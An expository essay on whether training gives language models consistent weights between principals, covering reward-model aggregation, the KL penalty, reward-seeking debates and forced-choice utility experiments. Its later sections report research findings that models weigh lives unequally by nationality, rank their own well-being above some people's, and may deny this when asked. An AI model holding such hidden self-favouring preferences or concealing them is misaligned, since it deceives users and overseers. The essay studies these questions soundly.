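Suppose a model in training has to choose between two new users, Ann and Bob, in two contexts that come up equally often. A unit of help is worth the same to each of them.

| Context | Ann's option | Bob's option | Graders reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 units for Ann | 2 units for Bob | Bob's option |
| 2 | 2 units for Ann | 3 units for Bob | Ann's option |

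Each of the graders' decisions may look reasonable by itself. Perhaps two teams wrote the guidelines for the two contexts and had different ideas about whose requests are urgent.

Let p be the probability that the model picks Bob's option in context 1, and q the probability that it picks Ann's in context 2. If the graders give 1 point for the option they favour and 0 for the other, the model's average score is (p + q)/2. This is highest when p and q are both 1, so training pushes the model towards that policy. Under it, one round of both contexts gives Ann and Bob 2 units each, while the opposite choices would have given them 3 each.

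No positive weights on Ann and Bob fit these choices. Picking 2 units for Bob over 3 for Ann requires Bob's weight to be at least 1.5 times Ann's, and picking 2 for Ann over 3 for Bob requires Ann's weight to be at least 1.5 times Bob's.

Alice made the same kind of mistake with her fruit, but she could discover it by counting her apples afterwards. The average score (p + q)/2 doesn't depend on how much Ann and Bob receive in total, and a higher p raises it whatever q is. More training therefore makes the model repeat the wasteful choices more reliably. The contexts are linked only because the same network handles both, so an update in context 1 can also change what the model does in context 2. This may make the model treat the two alike for a while. But if the network can tell the contexts apart, it scores higher by treating them differently, and further training will teach it to do so.

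A utility function that may depend on the context does fit the policy, but it only restates the grading guidelines.

### One score for both choices

Now suppose each episode contains both contexts, and the graders wait until the end and give one score based on what Ann and Bob received in total. There are four possible plans:

| Helped in context 1 | Helped in context 2 | Ann's total | Bob's total | Sum | Product |
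|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Ann | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Bob | Bob | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Bob | Ann | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Ann | Bob | 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 |

Any score that rises with both principals' totals is higher when each principal gets 3 than when each gets 2. If the score is the sum of the two totals, its average is 6 − p − q. Lowering p or q raises the average, so training moves the model to the plan that gives each principal 3.

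A score that ranks the plans correctly may still not be enough, because training improves the policy step by step from its current state. Suppose the score is the product of the totals, and p and q are the model's probabilities of making each of the separate graders' two choices. The average score is then 9(1 − p)(1 − q) + 4pq, which rises with p whenever q is above 9/13 (about 69%), and with q whenever p is above 9/13. A model that had first learned the separate graders' choices would therefore keep them, because changing only one would leave somebody with nothing and reduce the score from 4 to 0. A model that started by choosing at random would learn the better plan.

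When the score is the sum of Ann's and Bob's totals, graders don't need to wait until the end of the episode. That sum equals the total units delivered across the contexts, so graders who scored each context by units alone would have trained the same policy. The problem arose because the graders' implied weights differed between contexts. Scoring pooled totals prevents this by applying the same rule for trading Ann's units against Bob's throughout the episode.

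The model's choices still don't determine the weights exactly. The plan that gives each person 3 units has the highest weighted sum for any ratio of weights between 2:3 and 3:2. More choices in the episode would narrow this range, much as a longer list of options narrows Robert's price for a life. But if the graders use a different rule in other episodes, the model can learn a different ratio there.

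### What a reward model adds up

To fit a reward model to people's comparisons, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which output A beats output B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)). Here r(A) is the score the reward model gives A, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the two scores are equal. The reward model combines the interests of the raters, who may not be the people the finished system serves.

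Suppose 60% of raters prefer A by 1 unit of utility, 40% prefer B by 10 units, and everyone always picks their favourite. A wins 60% of the comparisons, so the best-fitting reward model scores A higher than B by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If every rater counts equally, though, B is better by 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 3.4 units per rater. The reward model would give the same scores if the minority preferred B by 1,000 units. A weighted sum of utilities favours A only if each of A's supporters counts more than 6⅔ times as much as each of B's.

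*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, an American aid programme for low-income students. A minority depends on this information, but training on pooled comparisons teaches the chatbot to leave it out.

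The paper proves that a reward model fitted in this way ranks outputs by their Borda count, named after an eighteenth-century voting rule. The Borda count of an output is the average probability that a rater prefers it to another output from the set. The result assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give each output any score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. At the best fit, a small change in any one score can't improve the fit further, and this requires that for every output y

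Borda(y) = the average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) over the outputs z in the set.

The share of comparisons that the model predicts y will win equals the share that y actually wins. The predicted share rises with r(y), so the output with the higher Borda count must have the higher score.

An output that nobody would choose can therefore change the result. Suppose the example has a third output, C, and the 60% rank the three A, B, C while the 40% rank them B, C, A. Everyone then likes C less than B. If raters compare all pairs equally often, A wins 60% of its comparisons. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%. The reward model now scores B above A, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

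Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that an output's Borda count is the share of other outputs that a rater likes less, averaged over the raters. For A's supporters, this share is 1 for A, ½ for B and 0 for C. For B's supporters, it is 0 for A, 1 for B and ½ for C. The averages are 0.6 for A, 0.7 for B and 0.2 for C. So the reward model does in a sense give every rater a fixed and equal weight, but it applies the weights to positions in a ranking, which depend on which outputs are in the data, and it has no fixed weights on how much each rater gains.

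*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives a sharper example with two equally common types of user. The first type values three responses at 6, 1 and 4, and the second values them at 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average, 5 against 4.5 for the first. Training on the comparisons ranks the second response above the first if the third response makes up 2% of the sampled alternatives, but reverses that order if it makes up 4%. A weighted sum puts the first response ahead of the second only if the first type of user counts more than 1.2 times as much as the second, so this small change in sampling moves the implied ratio of weights from below 1.2 to above it.

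The same paper finds that training tends to favour compromises. For example, one type of user loves long summaries, another loves short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones. Short and long summaries each have an average utility of 4/3, compared with 1 for medium ones, but the trained model favours medium summaries because two of the three types prefer them to short ones and two prefer them to long ones.

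Pooled comparisons sometimes rank outputs by average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for cases where the differences between raters are like random noise with the same distribution for every output. But they also prove that no method can always recover the ranking from anonymous comparisons, even with an unlimited number of them. A rater who picks A over B gives the same answer whether the difference in utility is 1 unit or 10.

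Raters reveal more about the strength of their preferences when they sometimes pick the option they value less. Suppose each rater in the first example follows the Bradley–Terry formula with their own utilities. A's supporters have only 1 unit at stake, so they pick A 73% of the time, while B's supporters almost always pick B. A then wins about 44% of the comparisons, and the reward model scores B higher. If every stake were five times as large, A would win about 60% and score higher again. This measure of intensity relies on an interpersonal comparison, because it assumes that raters who choose more consistently care more.

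Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much average utility can be lost when raters choose in this noisy way. They define a training method's distortion as the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average under the trained policy. Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1, and a rater who values one output at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time. If each rater makes only one comparison, then for any training method there is a population for which the best policy would be about two and a half times as good on average as the trained one. When raters almost always pick the output they value more, even when the difference is small, the worst case under standard preference training is at least about twice as bad as the best any method can guarantee. If raters always pick their favourite, the unavoidable loss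 also grows with the number of outputs.

Shirali and colleagues prove a result like Harsanyi's. If raters follow the Bradley–Terry formula, comparisons show differences in a user type's utilities but not the zero point. A rule for combining types should therefore rank outputs the same way whichever zero points one picks, and under weak conditions only a weighted sum (plus a constant) does. If the rule multiplies utilities instead, the ranking can change. With two types, an output with utilities 1 and 5 has a smaller product than one with utilities 2 and 3 (5 versus 6), but adding 10 to the first type's utilities reverses the order (55 versus 36). A sum with fixed weights is thus the natural target for this kind of training, even though training on anonymous comparisons can't reach it.

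According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers first reduce several raters' judgements on a pair of outputs to a majority verdict. The reward model then ranks outputs by how many majority contests they win, so a majority of 51% counts as much as one of 99%. *Differential Voting* (2026) shows more generally that the loss function, the formula that measures how badly the scores fit the comparisons, determines which voting rule the reward model follows.

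Real reward models also have to score outputs that no rater has seen, so their scores can't be set independently for each output. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem that a reward model that scores outputs by a weighted sum of their features can rank one output above another even when every rater prefers the other. This can happen because one set of parameters has to fit all the comparisons, and the best overall fit may get a unanimous pair wrong. A policy that followed these scores would violate the Pareto conditions in Harsanyi's theorem, and no set of positive weights would fit it.

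Richer data would help with much of this. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting scores to numerical ratings instead of comparisons recovers average utility if the ratings are utilities on a common scale. Halpern and colleagues cite work in which, under some structural conditions, two comparisons from each rater are enough to work out how common each type of rater is. A developer who knew these proportions could deliberately choose how much weight to give each type.

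### The pull of the base model

Developers usually don't let the model simply maximise the learned reward. They also penalise it for moving away from the base model it started from. For a given prompt, write π(y) for the probability that the trained model gives output y, and π₀(y) for the base model's probability. The algorithm then tries to maximise

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π₀(y))

where the sums run over all outputs. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero if the two models behave identically and positive otherwise, and β sets how heavily it counts. We can find the optimum in three steps.

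1. Since r(y) equals β ln exp(r(y)/β), the two sums combine into −β Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / (π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β))].
2. Let Z be the sum of π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all outputs, and let π\*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z. These values add up to 1, so π\* is a possible policy. The expression in step 1 now equals β ln Z minus β times the divergence of π from π\*.
3. The first term doesn't depend on π. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when π is the same as π\*, so π\* is the best policy.

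The optimal probability of each output is therefore proportional to its base probability times exp(r/β). For any two outputs A and B,

ln(π\*(A)/π\*(B)) = ln(π₀(A)/π₀(B)) + (r(A) − r(B))/β.

The usual way to infer a model's utilities from its choices is to fit a number to each option so that the difference between two options' numbers matches the log odds of choosing one over the other. The fitted utility is therefore the reward divided by β, plus the logarithm of the base model's probability of picking that option.

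Suppose the base model picks Ann's option over Bob's 80% of the time, perhaps because Ann's name comes first in the prompt, and the reward is 1 point higher for Bob's option. With β at 1, the trained model still picks Ann's option about 60% of the time, so the utilities fitted to its choices are higher for Ann's option even though Bob's earns more reward. With β at 0.5, it picks Ann's option only about 35% of the time.

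The base model's existing preferences can also make exchange rates look unstable when the reward counts everyone's hours equally. Suppose the reward is the total number of hours saved, and the base model chooses Ann's option over Bob's 80% of the time, however many hours each saves. With β at 1, the trained model chooses each option half the time when Bob's saves about 1.4 hours more than Ann's, so one hour for Ann ties with 2.4 for Bob, and ten hours for Ann tie with 11.4 for Bob. A researcher would infer an exchange rate of 2.4 from the first tie and 1.14 from the second, and might conclude that the model had no fixed weights.

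Shirali and colleagues' formula separates the two parts by taking the logarithm of π\*/π₀ for each option and multiplying the difference by β. The calculation requires access to both models, so someone who can query only the finished model can't do it.

The formula describes the optimum for a policy that can assign any probabilities to the responses to each prompt, and actual training may stop well short of it. The penalty can also worsen the problems with pooled comparisons. Gölz and colleagues find that when the policy can move only a limited distance from the base model, the worst-case loss in average utility can grow exponentially with how strongly raters' choices depend on differences in utility.

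### Whether training selects for utility maximisers

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues that the reward used in reinforcement learning should not be treated as the trained model's utility function, although textbooks describe the agent as learning to maximise it. On his account, reward shapes the policy without becoming something the policy pursues. In one of his examples, a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens whatever computations led to the reward, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. The robot may later learn that the button exists, but it has no particular drive to press it, because thoughts about the button have never led to a reward. Turner limits the claim to a family of common methods that directly adjust the probabilities of actions.

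Training selects for models that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that always goes along with reward. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, a model scores the same whether it seeks the goal, red objects or reward itself. He adds that evolution selected animals for spreading their genes, yet humans don't make this their main aim.

Others dispute how widely this holds. According to a forum question, *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer gwern argued in reply that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do produce agents that aim at reward. The robot example also fits language models less well, because the text they are trained on before reinforcement learning discusses reward, and they could already be reasoning about it when they receive their first score. Turner acknowledges in his essay that he had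 not yet analysed what starting from a pretrained language model would change.

This dispute matters less to the question of weights than one might expect. A model that cared only about reward would still choose Bob's option in context 1 and Ann's in context 2, because the graders reward those choices. Its utility function would be over points and would contain no stable weights on Ann and Bob.

In the post *Contra “Strong Coherence”* (2023), DragonGod goes further and doubts that training produces utility maximisers of any sort. The post defines a strongly coherent system as one whose decisions roughly maximise the expected value of a single fixed utility function over states of the world, and argues that no known animal is like this. Humans and other mammals value friendship, play and safety for their own sake, though these values presumably evolved because they helped animals to reproduce.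 Which value guides a decision depends on the situation. DragonGod expects deep learning to produce the same kind of values, which the post calls contextual influences on decision making. DragonGod asks for experiments that show systems becoming more coherent as they train for longer or grow larger, and labels the argument low-confidence speculation.

One commenter replied that a system can have such contextual values and still become more coherent. It would learn to keep its values from interfering with each other and resolve the conflicts it noticed among things it cared about, without ever adopting one utility function for everything. This is plausible for Ann and Bob. If a model with one habit of helping Bob and another of helping Ann had both contexts in view, it could see that swapping its choices would serve both habits better, without needing a general exchange rate between them.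 Another commenter expects that people or AI systems will eventually build a strongly coherent agent on purpose, for instance by making a model score every plan before it acts. That may be true, but the coherence would then come from deliberate design rather than ordinary training.

The best argument that training itself favours consistency comes from long tasks with a shared budget. An assistant that runs a month-long project makes hundreds of choices that draw on the same hours and may receive a single score at the end. If it trades Ann's units against Bob's at inconsistent rates, it lowers any score that rises with both totals. No grader could see these mistakes in single requests, but they reduce reward when whole projects are scored. A commenter on the 2023 post *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* makes the related argument that developers train for general competence, and that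 less coherent models will do worse in the market and perhaps in training.

This pressure is stronger when the inconsistency occurs more often. Suppose a project involves 200 choices worth 3 units each, and the score is the total number of units. If the model treats Ann and Bob inconsistently throughout, it loses a third of the score, and training should correct this quickly. If it does so in only one pair of choices, it loses 2 units out of 600. If scores also vary by about 5% from one attempt to the next, the graders would need about 450 attempts with each version for the difference between the averages to be as large as the noise in it. Training should therefore remove frequent inconsistencies but not rare ones. Bales expects much the same of the threat of exploitation. The pressure also applies only within an episode, so the weights the model gives Ann and Bob could still differ from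 one kind of project to another.

High training scores alone don't reveal which kind of system has developed. A December 2025 Redwood Research post on what it calls the behavioral selection model gives the same justification for three hypotheses about AI motivation. A model may seek reward, follow a mixture of context-dependent patterns, or pursue some nearly arbitrary long-term goal, and each can lead to behaviour that scores well in training. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that models which behave identically in training may behave very differently once people use them. It also concedes that the behavioral selection model leaves out how an AI system might change its own motivations by reflecting on them. Such reflection could make a system more consistent without any grader rewarding consistency.

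### Coherence and the length of tasks

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) reports that models' mistakes are less steady on long tasks, contrary to what one might expect if long tasks make models more consistent. Most of this work took place in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic. The researchers gave a model the same question at least 30 times and divided its error into bias, which is the error in its average answer, and variance, which is how much its answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance. It ranges from 0, when a model gives the same wrong answer every time, to 1, when all its error comes from variance.

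They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and multiple-choice questions about AI safety. In every setting, error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Harder questions need longer reasoning, so the researchers also compared different attempts at the same question. Attempts of above-median length were more incoherent than shorter ones, though about equally accurate. This comparison rules out differences in difficulty between questions as the explanation, but it doesn't show that longer reasoning causes incoherence, because a model may reason for longer when it is already confused.

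Larger models were not always steadier. In the Qwen3 family, error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions and stayed level or rose on the hardest, though the researchers call the latter trend noisy. They also trained small networks of various sizes to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Both bias and variance fell as the networks grew, but bias fell much faster, so in this simple setting size did more to help the networks learn the right goal than to help them pursue it consistently.

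The researchers conclude that the failures of future AI systems may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The forum post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that a model with a tiny variance and an even tinier bias counts as highly incoherent, although it hardly ever errs and might pursue a goal very effectively, while a broken model that always gives the same answer counts as perfectly coherent. A reply that appears to come from one of the researchers agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results mean for alignment. *Another short critique of the Anthropic “Hot Mess” paper* argues that the experiments don't settle the matter even on the paper's own definition, because the results also fit an explanation that has nothing to do with the particular models.

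A fully trained model that always picks Bob's option in context 1 and Ann's in context 2 has no variance. Its error, measured against the plan that gives each of them 3 units, is all bias, so its error-incoherence is 0 even though no positive weights fit its choices. A model that weighted Ann and Bob equally but added a lot of random noise to each decision would have high error-incoherence, even though its average choices would show stable weights. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether a single utility function fits a model's choices.

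The work of Hägele and colleagues is more relevant to whether a coherent utility function would govern what a model does over a long project. They argue that small random deviations accumulate over a series of actions unless something corrects them. One effective correction they found was averaging many attempts at the same question. The variance was inversely proportional to the number of attempts, as expected from theory, up to the 32 they tried. This works for exam questions but not for most projects, because an assistant that has already used Ben's hour on Ana's report can't give the hour back and try again.

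## Forced-choice experiments that fit a utility function to language models

Arguments about training don't establish what a finished model has learned, so researchers have also tested models directly. In a forced-choice experiment, they ask a model which of two outcomes it prefers, accept only "A" or "B" as an answer, and repeat this for thousands of pairs. They then check whether a single utility function reproduces the answers. Economists have long run similar tests on people, often asking them to choose what to buy within a budget instead of choosing between two outcomes.

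### Budget choices and GARP

Suppose the assistant has 12 credits a day to spend on extra help for Ana and Ben. On Monday an hour costs 1 credit for Ana and 2 for Ben, and the assistant buys 2 hours for Ana and 5 for Ben. On Tuesday the prices swap, and it buys 5 hours for Ana and 2 for Ben. Tuesday's purchase would have cost only 9 credits at Monday's prices, but the assistant passed it over. On Tuesday it passed over Monday's purchase, which would also have cost 9. No utility function that rises with both colleagues' hours fits these two choices.

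The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out such contradictions. Someone who picks X when Y costs no more reveals a preference for X over Y, and these preferences can form chains. Under GARP, someone who has revealed a preference for X over Y, directly or through a chain, never picks Y when X costs less. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite list of budget choices satisfies GARP exactly when some increasing utility function fits it.

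An efficiency index measures how close a list of choices comes to being consistent. Researchers compute it by counting an option as affordable only if it costs at most a fraction e of what the chooser spent, then lowering e from 1 until the contradictions disappear. In the example, they disappear once 12e drops below 9, so the index is 0.75. A perfectly consistent chooser scores 1.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, gave budgets of this kind to GPT-3.5. The tasks covered risk, time, food, and dividing money between the decision-maker and another person. GPT's choices came close to satisfying GARP, closer than those of human subjects, but its scores depended on how the researchers worded the budgets. The last task was an early measurement of how a language model trades one party's gain against another's, though one of the parties was the decision-maker.

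A perfect score of 1 wouldn't show that an assistant gives each colleague's hours a fixed weight. An assistant that always gives both colleagues the same number of hours would score 1 by buying 4 hours for each of them on both days. An assistant that counts their hours equally would also score 1, but it would buy 12 hours for whichever colleague's hours were cheaper that day.

### How *Utility Engineering* fits utilities

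Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested a much wider range of choices. Most of them work at the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. They put together 500 one-line outcomes, including the gift of a kayak, a job as a fry cook, a 10% fall in global poverty and a devastating asteroid strike. Their procedure has five steps:

1. They show a model two outcomes, describe them as observations about the state of the world, and ask which implied state it would prefer. The model may answer only "A" or "B".
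2. They ask ten times with one outcome listed first and ten times with the other listed first. The result is the share of the 20 answers that favours each outcome.
3. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, too many to test. The researchers start with 500 random pairs and fit rough utilities. They then add pairs that the rough utilities place close together and whose outcomes have come up in few comparisons, until they have 8,965.
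4. They fit two numbers to each outcome, a mean utility μ and a variance σ².
5. They check the fitted utilities against randomly chosen pairs that they left out of the fitting.

The fourth step uses a model named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. Each time the language model compares two outcomes, the Thurstonian model draws a utility for each from a bell curve, and the outcome with the higher draw wins. The probability that x beats y is then

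P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t. Suppose finishing Ana's report has a mean of 1.0 and a σ of 0.6, and finishing Ben's data has a mean of 0.2 and a σ of 0.8. The square root is 1, so the report wins with probability Φ(0.8), or 79%. That is about 16 of the 20 answers.

In the fifth step, a prediction is correct if it picks the outcome that won most of the model's answers. The formula gives x more than a 50% chance whenever its mean is higher than the other outcome's, so the score depends only on the order of the means. A high score is good evidence that one ranking covers all the outcomes, but it provides little evidence about the distances between their means, which lotteries and exchange rates depend on.

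### Completeness, transitivity, lotteries and scale

The researchers tested 18 open models and 5 proprietary ones. In the version of the work that appeared at the NeurIPS conference, Mazeika and colleagues compare GPT-4o with a program that answers at random:

| Measure | Random answers | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of answers for the favoured outcome | 58.7% | 90.3% |
| Left-out choices that the utilities predict | 50.3% | 92.0% |
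| Log probability of a cycle among three outcomes | −0.484 | −1.61 |

The first row is the researchers' proxy for completeness. Random answers score above 50% because 20 coin tosses rarely split evenly. More capable models gave more decisive answers, which the researchers interpreted as emerging completeness. This is their weakest finding, because a chooser can be indifferent between many outcomes and still have complete preferences. The forced choice also hides any gap in a model's preferences.

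The evidence on transitivity is better. The researchers drew sets of three outcomes and estimated how often a model's preferences among the three were circular. They report circular preferences less than 1% of the time in the largest models. If the logarithms in the table are base 10, the rate was about 2.5% for GPT-4o, compared with 33% for random answers.

The researchers say that all these measures improved with scale, but they plot them against scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, so it is more accurate to say that preferences become more coherent as models become more capable. The correlation between a model's MMLU score and how well utilities predicted its choices was 0.76. The comparison also mixes model families that differ in training as well as size, so it can't establish which difference is responsible.

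The researchers also fitted utilities to gambles, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. They compared each gamble's fitted utility with its expected utility, which it should equal under the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. The gap was smaller in models with higher MMLU scores, with a correlation of −0.87, or −0.68 for gambles whose prompts gave no probabilities. In one gamble without stated probabilities, they compared the utility of a Democrat winning the American presidency in 2028 with the average over individual candidates.

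This result is more impressive than the accuracy scores because the method doesn't force the two utility scales to agree. The theorem derives the distances between utilities from choices among gambles, while the Thurstonian fit derives them mostly from how often a model's answers vary. But the gap narrowed and did not close, so the result shows at most that capable models come closer to expected utility than weaker ones do.

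Different models' utilities also became more alike as the models became more capable. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that the models learned these utilities from overlapping pretraining data. If so, much of the coherence could arise before any reward training, from text in which people consistently treat some events as better than others.

Another of their experiments suggests that a ranking can be coherent at one moment but change over time. They offered models $1,000 now or between half and thirty times as much after a delay of 1 to 60 months. GPT-4o's answers fit a hyperbolic curve, on which a benefit delayed by t months keeps 1/(1 + kt) of its value, where k is a constant. If k is 0.1, $1,080 in a month is worth about $982 now, so the model would choose the immediate $1,000. If both payments are delayed by another year, the $1,080 is worth about $470 and the $1,000 about $455, so it would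 choose the $1,080. Once that year had passed, it would choose the $1,000 instead. An assistant that acted on such a curve would violate the dynamic consistency condition in Pitis's theorem, even with only one principal.

### From fitted utilities to exchange rates

To compare the value a model places on different people's lives, Mazeika and colleagues ask about different numbers of people in each group. For each group X they fit the curve

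U(N) = a ln N + b

where N is the number of people, and a and b are constants for that group. The exchange rate between two groups follows from the numbers at which their utilities are equal. Suppose, with figures invented for illustration, that a is 1 for both Japan and the United States, while b is 0.5 for Japan and −1.8 for the United States.

1. One Japanese life has a utility of ln 1 + 0.5, which is 0.5.
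2. N American lives have a utility of ln N − 1.8. This equals 0.5 when ln N is 2.3.
3. N is therefore e raised to the power 2.3, or about 10.

Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o's choices implied an exchange rate of roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and about ten Christian lives for one atheist life. The choices also ranked lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States. In a comparison of years of healthy life, GPT-4o's own well-being ranked above that of a middle-class American, and the well-being of other AI systems ranked above that of some named people. The researchers note that GPT-4o may deny such rankings if asked about them directly.

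A single rate exists only if the two curves have the same slope. If a were 0.8 for the United States, one Japanese life would have the same utility as about 18 American lives, but ten would equal about 315. The researchers combine comparisons in both directions to get one number for each pair of groups.

If the slopes are equal, the fitted ranking matches that of a chooser with fixed weights who counts each Japanese life ten times as much as an American one. But these comparisons don't test whether the model adds up the groups' welfare, as Harsanyi's formula requires, because they pit one group against another and never offer an outcome that saves people from both. The curve can't fill this gap, because ln 0 is minus infinity, so an outcome that saves nobody has no utility on it. A model that followed the curve would also make odd choices about gambles, preferring to save ten people for certain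 over an even chance of saving one or ninety.

The rates are also hard to interpret, because they depend on how much the model thinks each group gains as well as on any weights it gives to their welfare. A model could give everyone's welfare the same weight and still favour Nigerians over Americans if it assumed that the people saved in Nigeria were younger or less likely to get treatment otherwise. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that each model may judge outcomes against its own beliefs about the current state of the world. For example, a model that believed cancer had already been cured would place little value on the news that it had been. They found little distortion from this in practice, though they think it needs further study.

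The rates, whatever they measure, concern the people affected by an outcome, not the principals a model acts for. The model isn't acting for anyone in Japan or the United States when it chooses which of two pieces of news it would prefer. A shared assistant could strongly prefer some nationalities over others and still serve an American and a Japanese user equally well. It could also favour managers over junior staff while having no preference among nationalities.

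### Newer models

In June 2026, Yujun Zhou and Christopher Ackerman repeated the procedure on seven newer models for *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They needed each model's ranking of outcomes before they could test whether preferences affect the quality of its work. They used four sets of 136 to 168 outcomes. Three sets concerned saving some number of people of a given religion, people of a given nationality, or animals of a given species, and the fourth consisted of American policy proposals. They held back 5% of the pairs and fitted Thurstonian utilities to choices from the rest.

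The utilities predicted an average of 94.4% of the held-back choices across the 28 combinations of model and set, with a range of 88.9% to 100%. The averages by set were 98.6% for religions, 93.7% for animals, 93.4% for countries and 92.1% for policies. Saving more members of the same group nearly always had a higher utility than saving fewer.

This confirms that the original result wasn't limited to 2024 models. But numbers probably account for much of the accuracy in the first three sets. The religion outcomes range from one person to a thousand, so a rule that ignored religion and always saved more people would probably predict most of the choices. The policies have no numbers, so the 92.1% is better evidence about whether the models rank unlike things consistently.

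Zhou and Ackerman publish the top and bottom of each ranking, but not exchange rates. These are the results for countries:

| Model | Highest (60 people saved) | Lowest (1 person saved) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Kenya, Ethiopia, DR Congo | Russia, Saudi Arabia, Turkmenistan |
| Kimi K2.5 | Eswatini, DR Congo, Tanzania | North Korea, Saudi Arabia, Russia |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Indonesia, Bangladesh, Vietnam | Saudi Arabia, Russia, Turkmenistan |
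| GLM-5.1 | Nigeria, Sudan, Ethiopia | Norway, Saudi Arabia, Germany |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | DR Congo, Sudan, Yemen | Russia, Germany, United States |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Bangladesh, Yemen, Sudan | Saudi Arabia, Russia, Maldives |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | DR Congo, Ethiopia, Yemen | Finland, Norway, United Kingdom |

As with GPT-4o, poorer countries rank highest. Russia and Saudi Arabia are each among the bottom three for five models, and the United States for only one.

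Other preferences did not carry over to the newer models. DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3.5 9B rank saving Christians above saving atheists, whether one person is saved or a thousand, which reverses GPT-4o's order. GLM-5.1 and MiMo V2.5 Pro rank saving one artificial intelligence near the bottom of the animal set, close to saving one cockroach. The newer models also differ on species. DeepSeek V3.2 ranks saving 60 giraffes above saving one human, while Qwen3.6 Plus ranks saving one human above saving 60 of any animal in the set.

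An exchange rate taken from the logarithmic curve is less reliable when the model has made few comparisons near the point where the two groups tie. For Qwen3.6 Plus, saving one human has a utility of 2.15, saving one cockroach −2.49 and saving 60 cockroaches −1.94. A logarithmic curve through the two cockroach figures reaches 2.15 at about a quadrillion cockroaches. The model has never compared anything with that many cockroaches, and the curve's slope comes from a difference of 0.55 between two fitted numbers.

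### Utilities from token scores

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, the economists Joy Buchanan and Joshua Foster tested twelve models. Seven have public internals, so Buchanan and Foster could read the scores for the tokens "A" and "B" directly from a single run. For the other five, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, they mostly had to estimate the difference between the scores from repeated answers.

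They offered the models pairs of investment portfolios, each with an expected return μ between 2% and 18% and a standard deviation σ between 10% and 55%. They fitted the utility function

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where a higher β means a stronger aversion to risk. It was positive for all twelve models, ranging from about 0.003 for Qwen3 8B to about 0.011 for Ministral 3 8B. The difference is large enough to change decisions. Given a choice between a 6% return with a standard deviation of 10% and a 12% return with one of 30%, the utilities fitted to Qwen3 favour the second portfolio and those fitted to Ministral favour the first. The function accounted for at least 88% of the variation in the score differences of the seven open models, but fitted some of the others less well.

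Buchanan and Foster also ran six consistency tests, each scored from 0 to 1. Every model scored 1 for preferring portfolios with a higher return and less risk, and 1 for changing its preferences smoothly as a portfolio changed. Transitivity scores ranged from 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to 1. Nearly all the models almost always answered with one of the permitted letters, but Llama 3.1 70B put about a quarter of its probability on other tokens.

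The models did poorly on the other two tests. In one, the researchers listed the same portfolio as both A and B. A model with no bias would choose each letter half the time and score 1. Nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1, which corresponds to picking the same letter more than 95% of the time. In the other test, the researchers added a third portfolio that was worse than both originals. This should leave the odds between the original two unchanged, but no model scored above 0.92, and Gemma 4 31B scored only 0.122. GPT-4o's score of 0.301 corresponds to a shift in the odds by a factor of nearly six.

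Buchanan and Foster conclude that a model's order of preference is fairly stable but the strength of its preferences is not, and that this instability affects its choices only when it is close to indifferent. This gives more reason to trust rankings than exchange rates, which depend on the point where the model is indifferent between two options. Their evidence concerns one investor's money, so it involves no trade-offs between people. Separate tests would be needed to see whether preferences about lives or working hours follow the same pattern.

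### Does the format create the preferences?

The main objection to all these experiments is that a model may have no preference until a prompt forces it to choose. The model has to answer with a letter, and the experiment treats whatever determines that letter as a value. The order of the options, the wording of the question or the character the model is playing could all affect the answer. The formula for preference training gives another reason for doubt, since it implies that utilities fitted to a trained model's choices reflect the base model's tendencies as well as anything its developers rewarded.

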